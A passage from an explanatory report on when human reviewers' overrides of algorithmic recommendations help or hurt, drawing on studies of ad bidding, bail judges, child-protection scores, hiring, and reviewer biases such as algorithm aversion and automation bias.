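The platform didn't choose Xi'an at random, so something else may have changed there at the same time. A comparison with another city, Nanjing, gave consistent results, which makes this less likely. The gap in bids lasted only until the end of September, when the peak season for wedding advertising ended, so the study doesn't show whether recommendations have a lasting effect.

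Zhu and Song identified 88 advertisers who had copied a recommendation exactly at least once. These advertisers did so in only about 13.5% of their bid changes. Another 99 had bid above the lowest recommendation at least once but never matched one. The two groups bid similar amounts before the change, but afterwards only the first group's bids rose. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers formed the groups, because anyone who copies a high recommendation has by definition made a high bid.

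Zhu and Song prove that, under their assumptions, copying a recommended bid is never an advertiser's best strategy. The best bid depends on how much the advertiser values a click, and the chance that it exactly equals the platform's recommendation is zero. But a bid slightly off the best one can be nearly as profitable, so the proof doesn't show that copying costs the advertiser much.

In the researchers' simulations, when advertisers received recommendations for the top three places, their total gain, measured as the value of their clicks minus what they paid, fell by between 14% and 38%. The platform's revenue rose by between 19% and 91%. The ranges are wide because the results depend on what advertisers are willing to pay and how they bid when they ignore the advice, neither of which the researchers could observe directly.

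In every version, the platform gained more than the advertisers lost. The recommendations made the market as a whole more efficient because some businesses that valued clicks highly had been bidding too little to win good ad positions, and the recommendations moved them up. The platform would have seen higher adherence as a success, but an advertiser that worked out its own bid had good reason to ignore the recommendation.

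### When the auction rules change

A change in the auction rules is a good test of whether bidding systems adapt, because advertisers usually learn about it beforehand. In *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023) studied a platform that switched from second-price to first-price auctions in early 2019. Before the switch, bidders did best by bidding what an impression was worth to them. Afterward, winners paid their full bids, so bidders had to lower their bids below that value to make a profit.

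Bids did fall for most of the long-running ads in the study, by about 5% on average. To judge whether that was enough, the researchers calculated how much an impression would have to be worth to justify each new bid. Suppose a buyer used to bid €1.05 per thousand impressions and now bids €1.00, which wins 60% of auctions. A bid of €0.90 would win 50%. If a thousand impressions are still worth €1.05, the higher bid earns an average of €0.03 per thousand impressions auctioned (60% of €0.05) and the lower one €0.075 (50% of €0.15). The €1.00 bid is better than the €0.90 one only if a thousand impressions are worth more than €1.50.

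By this method's estimate, buyers bid on the average ad as if its value had risen by at least 30% when the rules changed. Three months later, bids were still too high for about three-quarters of the ads.

The bids came from buying firms' systems, so either the software failed to adjust or the people in charge of it failed to change its settings. This means the result isn't evidence that people are slow and software is fast. Alcobendas and Zeithammer also can't rule out that the buyers weren't paying attention to these ads. A person who knew about the new rules could have told the system to lower all its bids. Like Meehl's broken leg example, that correction would have been based on a rare and easily checked fact.

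The study covers a small selection of ads that ran for months, so it may exaggerate how badly the wider market adjusted. Ad prices on the website rose after the switch but returned to their earlier level within about five weeks. Other buyers may have adapted faster, or the same buyers may have done better with newer ads.

### Setting a minimum price for ad space

Websites that sell ad space also have to decide when to rely on a model. Many set a *reserve price*, the lowest amount they will accept for an impression. *How Websites Could Make More Money Selling Display Ads*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives an example of a second-price auction in which the highest bid is $1 and the next is 50 cents. The winner pays 50 cents if there is no reserve price, and 75 cents if the reserve is 75 cents. If the reserve is above $1, the site doesn't sell the impression.

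Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, ran 12 experiments with a large American publisher. In each, they paired two similar ad spaces, such as the top and bottom of the same site's pages, and randomly chose one to receive a reserve price calculated from a model. Revenue rose by an average of 32%. The published version of the research reports a 35% gain from the best reserve prices, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

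The publisher had previously used no reserve prices, so the experiments compare a model's reserve prices with having none. A manager who picked a sensible minimum price by hand might have achieved much of the same gain. The experiments also didn't let anyone override the model's prices, so they don't show whether overrides would have helped.

People did influence the results by restricting what the model could do. The model could have set a different reserve price for each advertiser, but the publisher wanted to treat advertisers fairly and keep its pricing simple, so reserve prices varied by site and type of ad but not by advertiser. The publisher may have given up some revenue as a result, and anyone comparing results by revenue alone would count that as a mistake.

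The experiments also contradicted the model's assumption that advertisers would bid the same amount whatever the reserve price. Advertisers raised their bids. Choi and Mela think that some had to reach a minimum number of people and bid more when that became harder. They calculate that the model's reserve prices were 27% too low as a result, and that correcting the assumption would raise profit by about another 9%, but they didn't test the corrected prices in these experiments. A salesperson who knew about advertisers' targets could have pointed out the problem earlier, allowing the publisher to correct the model instead of changing its prices one at a time.

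### Testing manual against automated bidding

Direct comparisons of manual and automated bidding come mostly from companies that sell marketing services or software. Inflow, a marketing agency, reports that its manual campaign did better than an automated one on desktops and tablets but much worse on phones. The agency split the results by device after seeing them, which makes it easier to find a favourable comparison by chance. It also hadn't been targeting phones in its search campaigns, so the result partly reflects that choice.

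Optmyzr, which sells ad-management software, compared advertisers who gave Google's automated bidding a target with those who didn't. Among advertisers who asked it for as many sales or other responses as possible, those without a target generally got better results. This could mean that people set bad targets, or that advertisers in difficult markets are more likely to set one. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, and it uses returns recorded in advertisers' accounts, not incremental value.

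Google lets advertisers run a better test by dividing a campaign's traffic at random between two bidding systems. It advises them to change only one thing at a time, choose campaigns with at least 30 conversions (sales or other desired responses) in the past 30 days, and ignore at least the first two weeks of results while the system adjusts. But with about 30 sales per system, one would have to produce roughly 70% more than the other for the test to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ignoring the first two weeks makes sense for a permanent change, but a correction for a three-day promotion would be over before the measurement began.

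Even a random split can mislead if the advertiser looks only at people who saw or clicked on an ad. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that platforms deliver each ad in a test to a different mix of users, so a difference in results may come from the users rather than the ads. Comparing two bidding systems can cause the same problem, because they win auctions for different people.

None of these studies randomly blocked some of the proposed overrides, as Zalando did with prices, so they can't show how much advertisers gain or lose by overriding a bidding system. An advertiser could find out by randomly assigning people to two groups with separate budgets and applying its override in only one. It would then add up all purchases in each group, including those by people who never saw the ad, and subtract what it spent on ads.

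Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and 1,880 of them would buy without any ads. In the group without the override, the system uses a value of €40 per sale and buys 12,000 clicks at €0.50 each. 240 sales follow these clicks, but half would have happened anyway, so the group makes 2,000 purchases in total. Each purchase earns €15 before ad costs, so the group earns €30,000, or €24,000 after the cost of the ads. In the other group, the advertiser overrides that value with €7.50, so the system buys only 2,000 clicks at €0.10 each. That group makes 1,900 purchases and earns €28,300 after the cost of the ads. The override adds €4,300 of profit, although the advertiser's usual report would show sales from ads falling from 240 to 40.

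## Overrides in courts, public agencies, hiring and admissions

Judges, child-protection workers and hiring managers decide about one person at a time, often with a file or an interview that the model hasn't used. This makes them more likely than an advertiser to have relevant information that is missing from the model's inputs. In the most detailed study, of a bail court, most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The evidence from child protection is more favourable to overrides.

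### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gave defendants points for facts such as age, prior arrests and pending charges, and converted the total into a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding it in 18% of all cases.

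Some of these overrides may have been accidental. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they never paid the bail the judge set. A judge who expected a defendant to pay could therefore override a release recommendation without meaning to.

At the same release rate, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 16% of released defendants missed a hearing or faced a new arrest, and the judges' overrides accounted for 2.4 percentage points of that 16%. The researchers calculate that automated decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They estimate that 69% of judges did worse than releasing defendants at random.

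Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The abstract includes the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The 69% and 2.4-point figures come from the 2023 working paper. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 42% to 97%, compared with about 78% to 100% for the 90% estimate.

The algorithm was only slightly better than a lottery at these release rates. If the court released the roughly 84% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, an estimated 13.8% of them would fail, compared with 14.7% if it released the same number at random. A judge whose released defendants failed 15% of the time would do worse than the lottery, but only 1.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

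The figures also suggest that judges may have detained some of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% failed, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have failed if everyone had gone free. These numbers imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have failed if released. That rate is very uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% changes it by about six points.

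Overrides would have been even less useful with a better model. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the same facts that the city's simple points system used. The new model lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points on average and did better than 95% of judges.

### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to rank individual judges, so Angelova and colleagues divided them into a weaker group, each at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and a stronger group of all the others. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm in the weaker group and 1.5 points lower in the stronger one. Sorting judges by their results exaggerates such gaps, but the differences weren't just luck. A judge who looked one point worse than another in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second.

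The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded facts. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

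To find out where the groups differed, the researchers built models that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, much as the metals company in the other experiment built models of its salespeople. The two groups' models performed almost equally well, and slightly worse than the city's algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that their departures from their usual rule were mostly noise. The stronger judges outperformed their model, probably because they departed from their usual rule when they knew something useful.

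Much of that information was in the written report that judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although those factors did predict misconduct. These consistent habits explain only about 1 point of the weaker group's 3.5-point shortfall. The other 2.5 points come from decisions that followed no pattern the researchers could find.

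One source of noise in judges' decisions was having recently heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as rape or homicide, while on pretrial release. Such a case had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk, but over the following four shifts the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. The effect had disappeared by the fourth shift.

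The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require bail money. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographics, especially race. These answers match the judges' decisions. The weaker judges required money more often, and the stronger judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

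If treatment makes people less likely to miss a hearing or commit a crime, it may explain part of the stronger judges' results, along with their choice of whom to release. A court that wanted to copy them would then need treatment places as well as better predictions.

The judges also had little chance to gather information themselves, because hearings usually lasted under five minutes and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. Reviewers who interview people at length may have more private information, but Pennsylvania's parole interviewers conducted long interviews and their ratings still predicted very little.

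### A risk score that was harsher than the judge

The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known American pretrial score, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from its interim data. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything.

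| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 70% | 76% |
| Judge was more lenient | 21% | 17% |
| Judge was harsher | 9% | 7% |

The left-hand column shows why adherence is a poor measure of influence. The judge agreed with 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, so most of the 76% adherence in the cases where the judge saw the score would have occurred anyway. Showing the score raised agreement by about 6 points but hardly changed how often the judge required cash bail, which was about a quarter of cases in both groups.

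Seeing the score didn't significantly change the judge's error rate, whether the error was requiring cash bail unnecessarily or releasing someone who went on to commit a crime. The researchers also looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, and found no sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override.

Following the score in every case would probably have been worse. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge required it for 25% when deciding without the score, and many of the extra people wouldn't have committed a new crime. The judge alone did better than the score alone if one considers an unnecessary demand for cash bail at least 1.8 times as bad as releasing a person who commits a new crime. At lower ratios the data are inconclusive, and they don't favour the score at any ratio.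 The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older open language model, and it did worse than the judge too.

The bail study and the Wisconsin analysis make different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they measured whether the judge or the algorithm ranked people better by risk. The Wisconsin analysis used the score's recommendations unchanged, with a cut-off much stricter than the judge's. The score might therefore have ranked defendants as well as the judge did and still made more errors. A court in this position could change the cut-off before concluding that it needs judges to correct the score.

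The score may also have been a weak predictor in Dane County. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, that people with high scores for missing hearings missed them only modestly more often than people with low ones. Court officials did respond to the scores. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when officials saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all defendants whose scores officials saw committed a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose scores they didn't see. Missed hearings and days in jail didn't clearly differ either.

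Griffin and colleagues offer a second possible explanation, that the choice between cash bail and a signature bond had little effect on defendants' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under one but not the other. If that is right, neither a better score nor better overrides could have reduced misconduct much. An organisation should therefore check that a decision affects the outcome before spending money to improve the decision.

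Other courts have had similarly limited results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5% when it abruptly introduced scores. The effect lasted no more than two months, so a short trial would have exaggerated the long-term benefit.

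Following recommendations more often doesn't guarantee better results either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their adherence returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

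A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether workers reject a model when it is wrong. Since August 2016, workers on the county's child-abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when deciding which calls to investigate. The score is the highest that either of two models gives any child involved in the call. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

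The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the system had shown workers incorrect scores, though most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

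Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper with the same title, found that workers had a slight tendency to accept wrong scores in the cases that needed approval, but still rejected the tool's recommendation appropriately in most cases. Workers also didn't overlook families just because the fault had made the score too low.

The workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which often supported the same conclusion as a correct score. A worker who ignored the score would therefore still have agreed with it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The county benefited equally whether or not workers noticed the fault, because their independent judgement limited the damage from the broken model. But workers who judge cases independently of the score may also reject many correct scores.

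The comparison also treats the corrected score as the right answer. It shows that workers can make up for bad data, but not that overriding correctly calculated scores protected children. This gives organisations some support for keeping reviewers mainly to catch technical faults, but they need other evidence to expect reviewers to outperform a working model.

Reviewers don't always catch errors in both directions. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where people made mistakes calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they became more lenient when a mistake made the recommendation for a violent offence too low.

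Two randomised trials suggest that child-protection staff make better decisions with an algorithm's score than without one. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave workers access to an algorithm when deciding which families to investigate. Across 4,681 cases, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29%. Workers also paid closer attention to other information that the algorithm had highlighted, so they seem to have used it to find relevant information in the file as well as to predict risk.

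In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo tested a risk score with supervisors in Northampton County on 4,752 child welfare referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the others. Fewer children had another maltreatment report. That is probably good news, although children in foster care may also have fewer reports because they no longer live with their families.

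Both trials are evidence of augmentation, but neither measures whether staff would have done even better by following the score every time. Any benefit doesn't necessarily come from following the score. In early results from one child-welfare trial, workers who had a tool became less likely to investigate the families it rated high-risk, yet there were still signs of benefit.

### Parole, case assignment and inspections

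Parole officers can often move a person to a different risk level from the one an algorithm recommends. In one study, officers reduced reoffending by moving people to a higher level. This is some of the most direct evidence that overrides can help. The officers may have recognised people who were more dangerous than their scores indicated, or closer supervision may reduce reoffending among almost anyone, in which case moving people up at random could have worked equally well. An agency could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the people officers chose with others who received the same extra supervision for unrelated reasons.

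The distinction matters because supervision places are limited. If officers are good at choosing whom to supervise, the agency should let them allocate the places it has. If supervision helps everyone equally, the officers' choices add nothing, and the agency needs more places instead.

At a government agency in Peru, having an algorithm instead of managers assign cases to staff reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, according to research from 2026. Managers may have known things the algorithm didn't, such as who was overloaded or had handled a similar case before. Much of this information changes from week to week, so it would be hard to keep in a database. Replacing the managers is comparable to blocking every override at once, so some of their individual choices may still have been worse than the algorithm's.

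When a city piloted a model to predict which restaurants were most likely to have health violations, the model improved predictions but not inspectors' decisions. Such predictions help only if they change which restaurants inspectors visit. Suppose 12 of the top 20 restaurants in a model's ranking of 100 have serious violations, compared with 8 of the 20 that inspectors would normally choose. If inspectors override the ranking and visit their usual 20, they still find 8.

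Inspectors may have good reasons to depart from such a list. Visiting three restaurants on one street takes less time than crossing the city for each one, and a department may want to inspect every restaurant occasionally. A fair test would count travel time and coverage as well as violations. The department could also build those goals into the ranking, then check whether inspectors find more violations when they still override it.

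### Exceptions in hiring and admissions

Hiring managers' overrides seem to have done more harm than good. According to Angelova and colleagues, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. If managers mostly overrode recommendations when they had spotted unusual talent, those who did so more often should have ended up with better hires.

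Comparing managers gives weaker evidence than blocking overrides at random would. A manager in a town with few applicants might have to accept people with poor recommendations, and would then have both more exceptions and worse hires. A manager may also hire someone because they can start tomorrow, even if they are likely to leave early, and a company that looks only at how long people stay will count that as an error.

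Employers also face the problem of selective labels. Suppose a manager makes ten exceptions, hiring five people the model rated poorly and rejecting five it rated highly. The company can check the performance of at most the five it hired. Even if all five do well, the manager may have rejected five people who would have done better.

Universities have the same gap in their records. Their overrides are also harder to judge because, as Angelova and colleagues point out, admissions officers may pursue several aims at once, unlike bail judges. An officer who admits a student with a modest predicted grade may be trying to build a balanced class, in which case low grades wouldn't show that the decision had failed. Dawes's test of his own exceptions at Oregon is useful here because it relied on his colleagues' ratings rather than later grades. A university can easily repeat it by not telling the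 raters which files are exceptions.

### Whose overrides widen or narrow racial gaps

An override policy can affect racial gaps without changing average accuracy. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to fail if released. About a third of the judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm would have produced. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so this court didn't face a simple tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. But even these judges did not eliminate the gap.

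Some of the noise in judges' decisions mainly harmed non-white defendants. In the shifts after a judge heard an unrelated defendant's violent-crime case, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by 0.7 points for white defendants. The drop for white defendants could be chance. Averaging across all defendants would have hidden most of the harm to non-white defendants.

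In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have produced significantly more errors for non-white defendants than the judge's unaided decisions did, mainly by requiring unnecessary cash bail where the judge was more lenient. For white defendants, the comparison was inconclusive. Showing the judge the score didn't clearly change the error rate for either group.

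The child-protection studies are also fairly reassuring about racial and economic gaps. In Allegheny County, these gaps in investigations stayed about the same after the county introduced the score. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that they would have been much larger if the county had followed the algorithm alone, because workers also relied on other facts. Grimon and Mills found that access to an algorithm reduced investigations of Black children, and that hospital admissions fell especially sharply among disadvantaged groups. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that their score widened racial gaps.

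In Kentucky, the main exception, Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others. Fogliato and colleagues describe two causes from an earlier version of the research: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

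Differences between counties in how judges respond to recommendations can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants, and without recommendations each grants lenient bail to half of them, regardless of race. The first county has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second has 20 white and 80 Black. After the state introduces recommendations, judges in the first county grant lenient bail to 90% of these defendants and judges in the second to 60%. The share receiving lenient bail rises from 50% to 84% for white defendants, but only to 66% for Black defendants.

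Training judges to ignore race wouldn't close that gap, because none of them is using race. The state would have to raise adherence in the second county or find out why judges there reject the recommendations. But if an individual judge overrides lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, the state needs to examine that judge's reasons case by case.

Treating two groups differently at the same score isn't always unfair, since the score may be less accurate for one of them. If it overstates Black defendants' risk, a judge who treats everyone with the same score alike will detain too many Black defendants, so a judge who releases more of them than the score recommends may be correcting the mistake. The bail study avoids this problem by comparing people with the same estimated chance of failing if released, but that requires judges to be assigned almost at random. Agencies that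 don't assign cases this way can at least record overrides by group, direction and reviewer, which would reveal both patterns found in Kentucky.

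## Why people override the wrong cases

The stronger bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, but they differed in which cases they chose to override. Some bad choices have little to do with the model. Zalando's managers set one discount for every country, and the weaker judges became stricter after an unrelated defendant's violent crime. Other bad choices are reactions to the recommendation itself. Some reviewers distrust a good model and override too much, while others have stopped reading the cases and override too little, and these problems need different remedies. An organisation can often use its override log to tell the causes apart, especially if the log includes the time spent on each case and the reviewer's own view before seeing the recommendation.

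### Distrust after a visible mistake

People often give up on a model after seeing it make mistakes, a reaction known as *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes earlier experiments by the same researchers, in which participants chose between a model's forecasts and a person's. Most chose the model when they knew nothing about its record. Those who had first watched it make forecasts were much more likely to choose the person, even if they had seen the model outperform the person. One explanation is that people expect a model to keep making mistakes but believe a person could get everything right.

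People don't necessarily distrust models from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and let them revise their guess. The advice was an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from people.

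These findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail and were comparing it with other people. In another of their experiments, the preference weakened when participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to a reviewer's position. Even the 0.45 weight was too low, because an average of several hundred guesses deserves more weight than one person's guess.

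Algorithm aversion would appear in a log as a jump in overrides after a large, visible error, including on products unrelated to the error. If overrides rise only on similar products, the response may be sensible, because the error may have revealed a fault that affects them too.

### Accepting recommendations without checking

Very high agreement with an algorithm is not necessarily a sign of automation bias. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia, predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, without recording a judgement of their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. But if few inmates reoffend, the system could still be right about most of the people it rates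 low-risk. The agreement rate for the people it flags would be more informative.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua sets out a theory in which a better model can make this problem worse. Checking takes effort, so a reviewer does it only when the recommendation leaves enough doubt. Suppose a reviewer checks only when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, and checking always finds the right answer. With a useless model, the reviewer checks every case and makes no mistakes. If each recommendation has a 92% chance of being right, the reviewer checks nothing and 8% of the decisions are wrong. A perfect model would leave no mistakes to find. Dell'Acqua accepts that real checks don't always find the right answer.

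To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and choose candidates who were good at maths. The résumés were based on people who had taken a maths test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were good at maths. He randomly assigned each recruiter to work with no AI or with one of three versions of an AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate their version was and practised with it before reviewing the 32 résumés that counted.

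| AI version | AI alone | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

There is only weak evidence for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that recruiters did worse with the stronger AI than with the weaker one because they paid less attention. The one-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The gap is clearer on a 10-point scale that also reflects recruiters' confidence, but still borderline. Recruiters with the stronger AI also spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI. It looks more as if the weaker AI made people try harder than as if the stronger one made them careless.

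Overrides caused the larger loss. Recruiters would have been right in 85% of cases if they had always followed the stronger AI, but they overrode it in about 26% of cases and were right in only 74% overall. This implies that out of every 26 overrides, roughly 8 corrected the AI and 18 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The calculation is rough, and for the weaker AI it implies that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes, which seems implausible. Still, an employer with this task would do better to let the stronger AI decide alone than to give recruiters a weaker one to keep them alert.

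People may also pay less attention to advice when they get it constantly. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people responded more strongly to advice when they received it less often. The paper suggests that people may get used to frequent advice, but says this needs more research.

A reviewer who has become inattentive will probably spend little time on each case and accept the model's low-confidence recommendations as readily as its high-confidence ones. Short review times alone are weak evidence of inattention, since an experienced reviewer may be quick. There is stronger evidence when the reviewer accepts errors that were planted as a test.

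### Giving the model the same weight every time

A reviewer can trust the model by the right amount on average and still override it in the wrong cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, describes a habit called naïve advice weighting. People make their own prediction and average it with the model's, using the same weights whether or not they have information that the model lacks.

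Suppose a model predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A manager expects 140 for both and always chooses the midpoint between the model's forecast and their own, which is 120. For one product, the manager knows about a promotion that isn't in the model's data and will add 40 sales, so the right forecast is 140. For the other, the manager has only a hunch, and the right forecast is 100. The manager's forecast is therefore 20 too low for the promoted product and 20 too high for the other. Trusting the model more would improve the forecast for the other product but worsen the one for the promoted product.

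In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with a model's help, and this habit raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The researchers then told participants which facts the model used, but not how it combined them. This cut the error by 25%, presumably because participants could see which of their own facts the model lacked. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to adjust the model's prediction only for private information, which cut the error by 34%. The manager in the example would then start from 100 for both products, add 40 for the promotion, and leave the other prediction unchanged. Real managers may find this harder, because they rarely know exactly how much a promotion will add.

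An organisation can detect the habit of averaging one's own forecast with the model's only if it records reviewers' forecasts before they see the model's. It can then calculate how far each reviewer's final forecast is from the model's, as a share of the gap between the two original forecasts. If that share is about the same whether or not the reviewer gave a specific reason, the reviewer is probably averaging. Someone who uses private information well would leave most recommendations alone and change a few by a lot.

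### Never finding out who was right

Missing outcomes make overrides hard for an analyst to judge, and they can also mislead the reviewer. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* considers someone who supervises a model in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and who checks whether the model was right only in cases where they decided to act. Such a doctor learns who was right after performing a biopsy that the model recommended against, but not after refusing one that it recommended.

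Suppose the model recommends ten biopsies a month and the doctor refuses four of them. After a year, the doctor has seen results for the 72 biopsies they accepted but none for the 48 they refused. If many of those 48 patients had cancer, the doctor might not find out for years, and would have no reason to refuse less often.

The paper proves that such a person may go on doubting the model forever, regularly overruling it without ever ignoring it completely. They may also come to believe, wrongly, that the model is better. These results are theoretical, so they don't measure how often real reviewers fail to learn, but they do show that an organisation can't rely on experience alone to correct bad overrides.

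An override rate that stays high for years is a warning sign when the reviewer never sees the outcomes of the rejected recommendations. If the same reviewer's other overrides improve with experience, the lack of feedback is a likely cause. Following up a random sample of the rejected recommendations, for example by giving patients a later scan, would show the reviewer some of the missing outcomes.

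### When departing from the model feels risky

A reviewer may believe a recommendation is wrong and still follow it to avoid blame. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse what happens when a mistake has worse consequences for the reviewer if they went against the model's advice. The reviewer might face an audit or public criticism, or might feel worse about the mistake.

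Suppose detaining a defendant who would have behaved does 1 unit of harm, and releasing one who then fails does 4. The judge should release anyone whose chance of failing is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose that if the algorithm recommended detention and the released defendant fails, the judge also faces criticism that they count as 5 more units of harm. The judge's limit for defendants the algorithm recommended detaining falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If the judge uses everything they know and puts such a defendant's risk at 15%, they will detain that defendant even though the original harms favor release, so the judge's private information is wasted.

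McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain assumptions, the designer should reduce how often the algorithm makes the recommendation that reviewers are afraid to reject. Another remedy is for the algorithm to make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. This withholds some information, but it lets reviewers use their own judgement without the extra risk of blame for rejecting a recommendation. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test either remedy on real reviewers. The judges who followed detention recommendations more closely just before competitive elections behaved as the theory would predict.

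If reviewers see a detailed risk score as well as the recommendation, the log can help identify this problem. For example, defendants just above and below the detention cut-off have almost the same risk, so a large jump in detentions there suggests that judges are reacting to the recommendation itself. If judges see only the recommendation, a jump is harder to interpret, because the recommendation is also their only information about the score.

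### Missing the worst recommendations

Reviewers may be especially bad at catching a model's worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online prediction experiment with 292 people, some of whom could adjust the recommendations they received. These participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and having the option to adjust made final decisions less accurate.

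People may override the wrong cases because they can't recognise a bad recommendation without some independent idea of the right answer. If a reviewer's own guess is wrong in the same direction as the model's, even a very bad recommendation will look reasonable. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who were less likely to follow faulty scores, had other evidence to check the scores against. Sele and Chugunova say that the effect of human review probably depends on the reviewer's expertise, the model's reliability and whether the reviewer can see and use the model's inputs.

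When an organisation learns the outcome regardless of what the reviewer decides, as with demand forecasts, it can check whether reviewers override the right cases. It can group past recommendations by the size of their error and calculate the override rate in each group. The rate should rise with the error. If it stays flat or falls, reviewers aren't finding the recommendations that most need correcting.

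### How override rights affect adoption

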